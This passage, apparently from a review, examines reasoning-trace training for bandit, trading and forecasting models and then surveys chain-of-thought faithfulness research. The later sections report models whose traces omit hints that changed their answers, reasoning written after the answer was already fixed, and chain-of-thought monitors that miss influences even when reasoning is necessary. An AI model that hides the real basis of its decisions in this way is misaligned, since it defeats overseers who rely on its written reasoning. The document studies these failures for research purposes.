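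Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between correct reasoning and correct action, but their measurements after training are of exploration. The share of arms the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. *PaperGuide* (2026) directly measures the gap before and after training, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to read research papers efficiently. On a three-armed version of the test, the model's reasoning was correct in 16.5% of steps, up from 13.7% before training. When its reasoning was correct, it chose the right action 50.3% of the time, up from 41.6%, compared with 33% for choosing at random. Even after training, the model failed to act on its correct reasoning about half the time.

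These are small models from 2024, and stronger ones may follow their own calculations more reliably. But the gap matters for trace training in general, because a developer who checks only the calculations in a trace can miss that the model doesn't follow them.

### A student greedier than its teacher

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, compared traces with three kinds of reward on the same bandit tasks. For trace training, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on about 32,000 UCB decisions with the full calculations. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own reasoning, and the reward was one of the following:

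- the payout itself, which depends on luck;
- a score for how close the chosen arm's true rate was to the best arm's, which removes the luck but requires the true odds;
- one point for choosing the same arm as UCB, and nothing otherwise.

The third reward teaches the model the expert's decisions without the expert's reasoning. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 64 new five-armed bandits with 300 pulls each. The last column counts the bandits in which the player never pulled the best arm after pull 150.

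| Player | Average payout | Best arm chosen | Best arm abandoned (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 |
| Rewarded by payout | 1.01 | 79.8% | 3 |
| Rewarded by true rate | 1.01 | 81.1% | 4 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 6 |
| Trained on UCB traces | 1.05 | 81.3% | 4 |
| UCB rule | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3 |
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 |

Rewarding the model for matching the expert's choices worked as well as training it to copy the expert's reasoning. This agrees with the flight-booking experiment, in which an optimal reasoner's recommendations were enough to teach a model. Reasoning traces had a clearer advantage in the 3-billion-parameter model. Its average payout was 0.43 before training, 0.69 with the payout reward, 0.95 with the reward for matching UCB and 1.04 with traces. The weaker model apparently could not work out a good method by itself,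 so it gained more from seeing one.

The researchers' main concern is that training made models greedier. The differences in the last column amount to only a few bandits, so they are weak evidence on their own, but the models' reasoning supports the concern. The 7-billion-parameter model rewarded for matching UCB used its own version of the formula in 98% of its traces. It replaced ln t with ln(n + 1), so the bonus depends only on how often the player has pulled that arm.

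In the example above, after C's loss, this version gives C a score of 0.67, which no longer rises while other arms are pulled. If A keeps averaging 0.60, C's score doesn't overtake A's until A has had about 260 pulls, compared with about 13 under the real rule. If A averages 0.68 or more, this version never picks C again. This makes little difference to the average payout over 300 pulls, because arms that start badly usually are bad. It matters more to someone who plays for longer or who needs to avoid doing badly on the occasional bandit in which the best arm starts badly.

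Trace training failed differently. Chen and colleagues trained one model on arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and tested it on arms whose rewards could be negative. The model made mistakes adding negative numbers, and its choices often didn't follow from its results. In one test with five arms, it chose an arm other than the one with the highest score in its own calculation 78% of the time, compared with 80% for random choice. The calculation it wrote out had lost nearly all connection with its choice. The model rewarded for matching UCB handled the same change much better.

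### Trading questions with four-stage traces

Models trained on bandit problems can copy a correct policy, but no such policy exists for trading. In *Learning to Trade Like an Expert*, Pan and Liew (2026) tried to create a substitute by having GPT-4o write 1,400 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 of them from ten textbooks and 400 from about 15 years of price data for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A typical question describes a falling price and a momentum indicator that suggests it may rise, then asks for the most prudent action.

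Three other models then answered every question. All three agreed on 1,139 questions. Two agreed on another 158, and their answer replaced GPT-4o's. Human experts settled the remaining 103, mostly by rewording them. Experts later checked 30 of the finished questions and agreed with the label on 29.

GPT-4o then expanded each training question into a structured trace with four stages:

1. **Contextualize:** describe the state of the market.
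2. **Organize:** state the objective and the constraints.
3. **Reason:** justify the chosen option and explain why the others are worse.
4. **Act:** turn the choice into a plan with entry conditions and limits on risk.

GPT-4o was given the answer first, so these are after-the-fact traces, although the answer was the committee's judgement and not a later price.

The correct answer was A or B in 76.9% of the questions and D in only 4.2%, so a model could improve its score by favoring A and B. Pan and Liew therefore included each of the 980 training questions with its four options in all 24 orders. They also varied some indicator settings, which brought the total to about 27,800 examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different versions of this material and tested it on 210 other questions, keeping the answer options in their original order.

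| Training | Checked labels | Traces | 24 orders | Correct (of 210) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 121 | 57.62% |
| Plain answers | No | No | No | 149 | 70.95% |
| Traces, original order | Yes | Yes | No | 161 | 76.67% |
| No traces, 24 orders | Yes | No | Yes | 97 | 46.19% |
| Everything | Yes | Yes | Yes | 173 | 82.38% |

With the full method, an 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.1, which scored 80.95%. Removing the traces lowered the score by 36 points. Pan and Liew conclude that structured training is crucial when learning from noisy financial data.

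### How much of the gain came from the traces

The 36-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of traces, because the model without them kept choosing the same option. A model that always gives the same letter is right on every question with that answer and wrong on the rest. Since A and B together made up over three quarters of the answers, such a model could score 46% without reading the questions.

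Shuffling the options into 24 orders probably contributed to the collapse. Each letter is correct in six of them, so no letter is a better guess than another until the model learns to connect it with the text of the option. A bare letter provides little information for training, whereas a trace discusses the options themselves. Traces may therefore have helped by making the shuffled questions learnable. But training on plain answers with the options in their original order raised accuracy by 13 points, so the model could learn without traces.

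The closest to a fair comparison is between plain answers, at 70.95%, and traces in the original order, at 76.67%. The gap is 12 of the 210 questions. It is at least twice its standard error only if there were 36 or fewer questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and the paper doesn't report that number.

The two models differed in their training labels as well as their traces. The plain-answer model learned from GPT-4o's original labels, before the committee and the experts changed the labels on up to 261 of the 1,400 questions. Those changes could easily account for a gap of 5.7 points.

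The test procedure may also have widened the gap. Pan and Liew asked every model to reason before answering and to write a similar amount of text. This was a sensible control for length, but it put the plain-answer model in a format it had not practised. In *Why2Speak*, models trained on decisions alone did much worse when they had to reason first. Testing a model trained on checked labels, without traces and in the original order, both with and without reasoning would have settled most of these questions.

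### From questions to a simulated portfolio

Pan and Liew then had the models manage a portfolio in 150 episodes of 25 steps, each about a month of trading. At every step the model saw a description of the market and its own past trades, and chose one of nine positions. Four were long positions of different sizes, which gain when the price rises, four were short positions of different sizes, which gain when the price falls, and one was neutral. The model could borrow to hold positions of up to 2.5 times its capital, and trading was free.

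The episodes included 50 in rising markets, 50 in falling ones and 50 in mixed ones. "Exposure" in the table is the average size of the position relative to capital, whether long or short. The next column is the average return divided by that exposure. The other figures are percentage returns per episode.

| Model | Average return | Exposure | Return per unit | Rising | Falling | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
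| Everything | 7.64 | 1.70 | 4.5 | 43.66 | −21.67 | 0.93 |
| Traces, original order | 3.07 | 0.96 | 3.2 | 22.39 | −13.39 | 0.22 |
| Plain answers | 1.36 | 1.22 | 1.1 | 27.57 | −14.25 | 0.19 |
| Llama, untrained | 6.23 | 1.11 | 5.6 | 24.61 | −4.93 | −0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6.33 | 0.87 | 7.3 | 10.71 | 8.05 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.08 | 0.68 | 10.4 | 10.52 | 9.81 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.04 | 0.82 | 14.7 | 21.26 | 14.59 | 0.26 |

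The model with no traces and 24 orders is missing because it chose the same position every time.

Among the three fine-tuned models, returns rise with accuracy on the questions, and Pan and Liew present this as a sign that better reasoning carries over to trading. But the untrained Llama answered far fewer questions correctly than any of the three, yet earned more than two of them. Training on traces in the original order raised accuracy by 19 points but halved the average return.

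The full model earned more than the untrained one by taking much larger positions, but its return per unit of exposure was lower, at 4.5 compared with 5.6. In falling markets, it had the worst average loss of any model in the study, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made money by going short. All three fine-tuned models lost at least 13% in these markets, compared with 5% for the untrained Llama. Since the plain-answer model also lost this much, the tendency to bet on rising prices probably came more from the questions and their labels than from the traces.

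### Separating skill from market exposure

A trader's return has two parts:

return = exposure × market return + skill.

If a share rises by 5%, a trader with a long position of 1.7 times their capital earns 8.5% without any judgement. Skill is the return left after subtracting that amount, including any gain from changing position at the right time. The usual way to measure it is to compare the trader's return with what buying and holding at the same exposure would have earned over the same period.

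Pan and Liew left buy-and-hold returns out of their results table, although they used them to sort the episodes. Because of that sorting, a permanent long position must gain in every clearly rising episode and lose in every clearly falling one. The full model shows the same pattern. It also changed its position much less than the untrained model, with changes totaling 83% per episode compared with 285%. If the shares gained 4.5% on average over the 150 episodes, holding a long position of 1.70 would have earned the same 7.64%.

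The same problem affects the claim that the model controlled its risk in rising markets. Its worst 5% of episodes there gained 8.19% on average, but that is only two or three of 50 episodes, all from a group the researchers had defined by rising prices.

Results in the mixed markets are better evidence of skill, because exposure earns little when prices end up roughly where they started. The full model gained 0.93% there, while the untrained model lost 0.99%. The improvement is modest and has no published margin of error. GPT-5.1 achieved nearly the same return with less than half the exposure, and real trading costs would reduce the gain.

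### How Trading-R1 rebuilt its rationales

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, combined trace training with rewards based on prices. They collected news, financial statements, price indicators and economic data for 14 large American shares and funds from January 2024 to May 2025, and turned these into about 100,000 training samples. They wanted traces from OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, but these models return their conclusions without their full reasoning. The researchers therefore rebuilt it in three steps:

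1. They gave the data for one share on one day to o3-mini or o4-mini and recorded its recommendation.
2. A second model saw the data and the recommendation, and inferred the main steps that could have led there.
3. A smaller model expanded each step, and a program joined the pieces into one long trace.

The rebuilt trace is a plausible argument for the recommendation, but the procedure doesn't check whether o3-mini or o4-mini reasoned that way. If the model relied mainly on a recent price trend, the trace may still give equal space to earnings and news.

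The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B in three stages. The first taught it to organise a report, the second to support its claims with quotations and sources, and the third to choose among five recommendations from "strong sell" to "strong buy". In each stage, they fine-tuned the model on traces, trained it with GRPO, and then fine-tuned it on selected outputs of its own. They had earlier tried rewarding format and results together from the start, but training was unstable and the reports were incoherent.

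Much of this training targeted the form of the output. The first stage's reward counted sections, headings, bullet points and tables. The second stage's reward checked that each point contained a quotation and a source, but its formula did not test whether the quotation supported the claim. The training first used outcomes in the third stage, where the researchers kept only outputs that had predicted the right direction. This filter can also keep outputs that were right by luck.

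The correct recommendation for each day came from price changes over 3, 7 and 15 days, divided by how much those changes usually varied. The paper's text describes these as later price changes, but the printed algorithm compares each price with earlier ones. If the program did the same, the model could earn its reward by recognizing a past trend, without predicting anything.

The labels also favoured buying by design. 47% of them were "buy" or "strong buy", and 15% were "sell" or "strong sell". With these proportions and the printed reward table, a model that always answered "buy" would average −0.06 points per decision, and one that always answered "sell" would average −0.92. A model with no information about a stock would therefore learn to recommend buying it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of large, successful companies during a rising market gave the model a structural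 bias towards buying.

### What the Trading-R1 backtest can show

A backtest applies a trading method to past prices. Xiao and colleagues backtested their method on five stocks and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, from June to August 2024. The table shows the average of the six returns.

| Model | Average return |
|---|---|
| Trading-R1 | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.8% |
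| Reinforcement learning only | 1.5% |
| o3-mini | −0.7% |
| Qwen 4B, untrained | −1.1% |
| o4-mini | −1.5% |

The full method beat both partial versions on all six assets, which is some evidence for combining traces with outcome rewards. The two partial versions are too close to rank, and each beat the other on three assets. No version learned from recommendations alone, so the test doesn't show whether the rebuilt rationales improved on them.

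Puzzlingly, the model fine-tuned on rationales for o3-mini's and o4-mini's recommendations made money, although both teachers lost money on average over this period. If the traces had only passed on the teachers' judgement, the student should have lost money too. The paper says the traces support decisions consistent with the price-based labels. If the researchers used those labels to choose among the recommendations, outcomes had already shaped the traces, which could explain the profit. A bias towards buying while prices rose could also explain it, and there is again no buy-and-hold baseline for comparison.

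The test period also doesn't fairly simulate the future. The researchers excluded those three months from training but trained on the following nine, when news and financial reports could have revealed what had happened that summer.

Three months is also very short. The Sharpe ratio, the usual measure of return for a given amount of risk, is the average return above a safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of the returns. The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 2 for three months. The paper highlights a ratio of 1.80 on Apple shares against GPT-4.1's 1.24, a difference of 0.56. Testing six assets doesn't make up for the short period, because five of them are large technology companies that tend to move together and also make up much of the sixth.

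The backtest can therefore show that a 4-billion-parameter model learned to turn long financial documents into usable recommendations, and that in one summer it earned more with the combined training than with any part of that training alone. Xiao and colleagues recommend the model for research support and drafting, but advise against relying on it for high-stakes decisions.

### A test with the index beside it

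Despite the similar name, *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a separate project with a better test. The team trained Qwen3-8B to pick Chinese shares using news from July 2024 to June 2025, then tested it over the following four months on Chinese shares and on American shares, which it had not trained on. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and reported the index's results beside the models'.

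One version of the model received a reward only for beating the index over ten days. For two others, the reward also depended on a judge model's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the evidence, reasoning and decision fitted together. The "fixed" version added twice this score to the profit. The "scaled" version multiplied the profit or loss by a factor that depended on the score. A 4% gain counted as 6% with perfect reasoning and 2% with the worst, while a 4% loss counted as 4% with perfect reasoning and 8% with the worst.

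| | China, return | China, Sharpe ratio | US, return | US, Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 17.9% | 3.31 | 10.4% | 2.42 |
| Untrained model | 32.6% | 2.79 | 16.9% | 2.18 |
| Profit only | 37.6% | 3.03 | 12.6% | 1.71 |
| Profit and reasoning, fixed | 39.4% | 3.07 | 11.4% | 1.47 |
| Profit and reasoning, scaled | 37.8% | 3.04 | 15.3% | 1.95 |

In the Chinese results, every trained model earned more than twice as much as the market index. But the index had a higher Sharpe ratio than any of them, so the models' extra return came with a more than proportionate increase in risk. The models were also already earning most of that return before they were trained.

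On American shares, the untrained model earned more on average than every trained version. Its lead over the scaled version is small compared with the variation between runs, but its lead over the other two is more than twice the standard error. What the models learned from a year of Chinese prices evidently didn't carry over. Sun and colleagues suspect that the profit-only model had memorised which shares were doing well. In China, that model's rate of unsupported claims rose from 1.9% to 22.5%, while in both versions with a reward for reasoning the rate fell below 0.5%. The same kind of judge supplied the reward and the measurement, so the low figures partly reflect training to satisfy that kind of judge.

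The variation between runs doesn't include market luck, because every run traded in the same four months. A method with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which would please most investors, needs about four years of returns before its measured ratio reaches twice the standard error. For a language model, those years should also come after its training data ends, and developers will usually have replaced the model by then.

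## Does the written reasoning drive the decision?

If an investor can't tell from a trading model's returns, within its working life, whether its judgement is sound, they may want to read its reasoning instead. That helps only if the written reasoning is faithful to the computation behind the trade. Researchers have tested this by changing the question or the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, and by examining the model's internal activity. They developed most of these tests on questions with fixed options, so the tests need some adjustment to work on forecasts.

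### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They slipped clues into prompts, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always option A. Models followed such clues without mentioning them in their reasoning. A typical version of the test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
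2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. If its answer switches to that option, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the trace gives the hint as a reason.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained to reason mention the hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned these hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

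*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. On 498 questions with several kinds of hint, the models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace openly relied on the hint. The share that did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also varied with the kind of hint. The last column shows the results of a second way of judging the same traces.

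| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
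| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The second method searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and used three other models to check only the traces without a match. A trace that names the professor therefore passes even if it later attributes the answer to the model's own reasoning, which probably explains most of the gap in that row. The wording of the hints also matters. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the 2025 study, and Young's hints were more explicit. A single percentage from a hint test therefore isn't a fixed property of a model.

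Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the gap may also arise because short answers leave out most of the reasoning.

A trace that doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer has left out a real cause. But a trace can mention the hint and still misdescribe everything else, or mention it only because it mentions everything. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) inserted random words into questions and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that had changed the answer. On commonsense questions, Llama 2 70B left out such words only 24% of the time, its lowest rate across three tasks. But its explanations repeated much of the question, so they mentioned words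 that had no effect nearly as often as words that did. The correlation between a word's effect on the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 on a task where the model left out influential words slightly more often.

### Cutting or altering the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the questions the same but cut reasoning traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased steps, then checked whether the answers changed. How much the answers depended on the traces varied widely from task to task.

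In the SpaceX example, a researcher could stop the trace after its first sentence and ask for a forecast. If the forecast is still 78%, the model didn't need the rest of the text to reach that number. The researcher could also change the February odds and see whether the forecast changes with them.

If the model goes on writing after the altered step, it may correct the mistake, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that it didn't use the step. If the answer does change, the cause may be the text's odd appearance rather than its meaning. For this reason, *Why2Speak* compared cut traces with filler of the same length in its audits.

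Tests of this kind also agree poorly with expert judgement. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared them with expert labels on logic questions answered by four models. Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) ranged from −0.15 to 0.13 for cutting the trace short, from −0.08 to 0.15 for removing steps and from 0.06 to 0.30 for adding mistakes. The expert labels may be at fault instead, because experts who read a trace can't see the computation behind it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that even the best "ground truth" for faithfulness so far is tied to particular tasks.

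### Reading the answer before the trace ends

A third approach is to find when the model's answer becomes fixed. If it is fixed by the second sentence of the reasoning, the later sentences can't have produced it.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answer from the first part of a reasoning trace. They trained probes on the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, interrupted the models to make them answer, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the partial trace. On general-knowledge questions, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, long before a conclusion appeared in the text. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, its internal confidence in its answer was over 90% before it wrote anything. That confidence did not change as it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went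 through the four options three times.

On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, so the text kept pace with the model's internal state. On the general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or backtracked about twice as often when its internal confidence wasn't high throughout.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they used the model's internal activity to estimate the probability it assigned to the correct answer. They counted the model as committed once this passed 30%, and checked whether the answer had appeared in the trace yet. These two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches their software detected, 58.0% were steps where the trace contained further deliberation but the estimated probability barely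 changed.

The 61.9% can't be read as the share of honest steps, because a trace that works carefully towards an answer and states it only at the end counts as mismatched for every step after the estimate passes 30%. Changing the text gives better evidence. When Li and colleagues replaced steps that seemed to do nothing, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting a trace off at a step that seemed to do nothing also gave 7.8 points higher accuracy than cutting it off at a random point, though part of this gain may be because such steps tend to come later.

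Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They found that models often move from shifting guesses to a stable answer in a single step, and that stopping the reasoning there shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance.

A probe can show that a model holds information about the answer, but not that the model uses it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this on decisions about whether to call a software tool. Their probes could sometimes read the decision before the model had written a word. They then pushed the model's internal activity towards the opposite decision, which reversed between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the test. In its written reasoning, the model often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

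### Which steps matter

Even when a trace affects the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts affect it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had the model finish the trace 50 times from each step. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the share of endings that reached the original answer.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and this did not change its chance of reaching the answer it eventually gave. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, that chance rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look equally important. Steps that shifted the chance by more than ten percentage points were rare, making up 1.8% of steps for a small Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off.

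Du and colleagues then tested whether language-model judges could find these steps by reading. The result applies to human readers only by analogy. Without special training, even the best judge did poorly. They also trained judges for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps each one rated most important. When the final answer was wrong, 55% to 60% of those steps mattered, close to the maximum that the noisy measurements allow. When the answer was right, only 8% to 16% did, out of a possible 72%. Trained judges can often spot where reasoning went wrong, but rarely what made it succeed. This matters for anyone who grades the steps of good forecasts to decide what a model should imitate.

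The measure can give an importance of zero to a sentence that the forecast depends on. This happens when the model would have written something similar anyway, for example because it always considers what happens if the February test fails.

### A detector that uses internal states

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried to detect unfaithful traces automatically. Their software feeds a finished trace through a model and translates the activity in each layer into related words. A simple classifier then predicts whether the trace is faithful from how these words change across layers and over the course of the trace.

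Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful traces and the share of unfaithful traces that the detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. Over five datasets, the detector averaged 0.749 with a small Qwen3 model and 0.737 with Llama 3.1 8B. Small language models that judged only the text averaged 0.58 and 0.50.

A score of 0.75 is too low for checking individual decisions. Suppose 20 of 100 traces are unfaithful and the detector is right about three quarters of each kind. It will flag 15 of the unfaithful traces and 20 of the faithful ones, so most of its warnings will be false. Other models had written most of the traces, so the detector was usually measuring how one model responds to another's text and could not observe the computation that produced the answer.

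### When the answer is a probability

Many of these tests record only whether the answer changed. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), for example, has a model edit its explanation to support a different answer, and counts the original as faithful only if the prediction flips. Siegel and colleagues point out that such rules count a rise in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% as an effect, but ignore a much larger rise from 1% to 49%.

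Suppose a model forecasts whether a bill will become law. Its trace gives the bill an 80% chance of clearing committee, a 70% chance of becoming law if it does, and a 30% chance if it doesn't, because supporters could attach it to another bill. The forecast is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

If a researcher changes the committee's 80% to 70%, the trace implies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The table shows how three models might respond to this edit and to larger ones.

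| Chance of clearing committee | Forecast the trace implies | Model that follows the trace | Model that follows it halfway | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (original) | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 70% | 58% | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| 40% | 46% | 46% | 54% | 62% |
| 10% | 34% | 34% | 48% | 62% |

Counting flips across 50% doesn't distinguish the three models after the first edit. By that count, the halfway model seems to ignore the trace after the second edit and to follow it completely after the third. The shift in the stated probability distinguishes the models whatever the size of the edit, because dividing it by the shift the trace implies gives 1 for the first model, 0.5 for the halfway model and 0 for the third.

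Small shifts in a forecast can also change decisions. If the market price is 60 cents, a trader who forecasts 62% would buy and one who forecasts 58% would sell, although both think "yes" is more likely than not.

For questions with fixed options, counting how often the answer flips may be enough. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that a correlation based only on flips predicted most of the variance in Siegel and colleagues' measure, which uses the full shift in probabilities. But a forecast is itself a probability, and most edits to a sensible trace will not move it across 50%, so counting flips would miss the smaller shifts.

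Measuring a shift requires repeated runs because a model's forecasts vary even when nothing has changed. If repeated forecasts have a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of 6 × √(2/n). For a 4-point shift to be twice its standard error, a researcher needs 18 runs with the original trace and 18 with the edited one. Researchers with access to the model's token probabilities can avoid most of these runs by calculating the average forecast that follows a fixed trace.

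For rare events, percentage points are the wrong scale. Changes from 1% to 5% and from 62% to 58% are both 4 points, but the first multiplies an insurer's expected claims by five. The logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), reflects this difference, changing by 1.65 in the first case and 0.17 in the second.

Many traces contain no arithmetic, so they don't imply an exact forecast. If the edited step says that the bill's sponsor has lost support, a researcher can predict only that the forecast should fall. The researcher then needs to compare the size of the fall with a baseline, such as the change caused by an equally long edit to an irrelevant sentence.

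### Removing the evidence behind a forecast

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast. It answers open-ended questions with the help of news articles and states its confidence in its answer. The researchers removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions and compared the model's average confidence over three runs with and without the article. They also measured how much the wording of the reasoning traces changed, beyond the usual variation between runs.

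In 460 of 1,303 cases, removing an article moved the confidence by more than 5 points. In 107 of those (23%), the trace showed no change beyond that variation. Across all cases, the correlation between the change in confidence and the change in the trace was only 0.22.

The 23% may be too high. With three runs on each side and a standard deviation of 6 points, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 5 points nearly a third of the time. In those cases the article had no real effect, so there was no reason for the trace to change. The measure also misses some real effects, such as a move from 62% to 58%, or a switch from one answer to another at the same confidence, because it tracks only large changes in stated confidence.

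When the researchers added a misleading article instead, the model usually accepted the false evidence, but its traces disclosed that influence much more often. The model accepted and cited the evidence on 81% of 489 questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

Reasoning often didn't change the forecasts of a larger version, Eternis-Forecaster 32B. When the researchers made it answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions. Its confidence with and without reasoning had a correlation of 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and left it unchanged 72% of the time.

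These forecasts therefore depended mostly on what the model had taken from the prompt before it began to write. The study comes from Eternis, which trained the forecaster, and Goodfire. Goodfire makes tools for studying models' internal activity, so it has an interest in showing that reading traces is not enough to understand a model.

### Artificial hints and necessary reasoning

Critics of hint tests object that a model's failure to mention a hint is weak evidence about how it reasons in ordinary use. Forecasting prompts rarely include a leaked answer, and a hint lets the model answer without working anything out. Du and colleagues found some support for this objection. They gave a small Qwen3 model 100 descriptions of everyday moral disputes and asked who was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its reasoning traces contained at least one step that made a lasting difference to the likely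 answer, compared with only 15% when it was given a hint.

Some hints occur naturally, though. A forecasting prompt often includes the market price, which is a helpful hint, and a model might copy it while writing about the news. Young describes an earlier experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A developer could test for unacknowledged copying by changing the price in the prompt from 60 to 70 cents and checking whether the forecast changes and whether the price appears in the trace.

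Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) gave a stronger reply to the hint studies in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They argued that earlier failures came from tasks the model could do without writing anything. In such tasks, the trace can be a justification for an answer the model already has. When the calculation is too long to do internally, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them, so a reader can see them. The word problems about manatees fit this argument, since models needed valid traces only for the longer chains of calculation. So do Boppana and colleagues' results, in which traces kept pace with the model's internal state on hard questions and lagged behind it on easy ones.

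Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, showed that the argument has a gap. They gave models difficult medical cases and removed one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex. They counted reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same diagnosis without it. If the model reaches a diagnosis with probability p₁ when the fact is present and p₀ when it is absent, the fact must have influenced at least

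(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of those diagnoses. With probabilities of 40% and 30%, for example, that is a quarter of them. Among correct diagnoses that needed reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and a clinical attribute at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned the influence of either.

Bürger and colleagues' explanation is that a task can require written reasoning without requiring it for every factor. A model may have to convert laboratory values step by step, then take the patient's sex into account in a single internal calculation that leaves no text. They expect written reasoning to become reliable about a factor only when the model needs many consecutive steps to process that factor, but they haven't yet tested this.

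### Which uncertain decisions need written reasoning

On this evidence, traces are least reliable for quick judgements from material in the prompt, such as naming the likely winner of an election from five news articles, deciding whether to buy a share after a headline, or judging whether a remark in a meeting needs correcting. A capable model can make such choices immediately, and Eternis-Forecaster usually did. Its trace may still list sensible considerations, but a reader shouldn't assume that they produced its answer.

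Traces should be more informative when a decision requires a long calculation, such as checking a portfolio of forty positions against several risk limits, combining a dozen conditional probabilities, or using hundreds of past results to work out which option to try next. They should also be more informative for research that takes many searches, because each query depends on what the model found before, and the record includes the documents it had seen. Even then, a model may calculate correctly but act differently, as models did in the bandit experiments.

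Developers can test whether a decision depends on the written reasoning by collecting forecasts with and without it. If the probabilities and Brier scores are nearly the same, the model didn't need the reasoning. If the forecasts are much better with reasoning, writing it helped, though the benefit could come from the extra computation rather than the content of the text.

Many forecasts mix the two kinds of work. In the example of the bill, the model may need its written steps to combine the probabilities, especially if there are many. But the 80% chance of clearing committee is a quick judgement. If the sponsor's party influenced that number, the trace could leave this out and still contain correct arithmetic. To detect the influence, a researcher would have to change the sponsor's party in the prompt and see whether the 80% changes, because editing the trace wouldn't reveal it.

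## How training changes the link between reasoning and decision

Trace training may not fix a model whose forecasts don't depend on its written reasoning. It teaches the model to write careful steps followed immediately by a forecast, but it rewards the model for producing the right text, and the model can produce the right forecast without using the steps.

### Why a model can ignore what it writes

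During supervised fine-tuning on the SpaceX trace, the model can lower its loss on the forecast either by reading 78% off the calculation or by learning that questions like this one usually lead to forecasts in the high seventies. Each question comes with a trace that agrees with the target, so the loss can't be used to tell the two methods apart. The model never sees the same question with different odds in the trace and a forecast changed to match.

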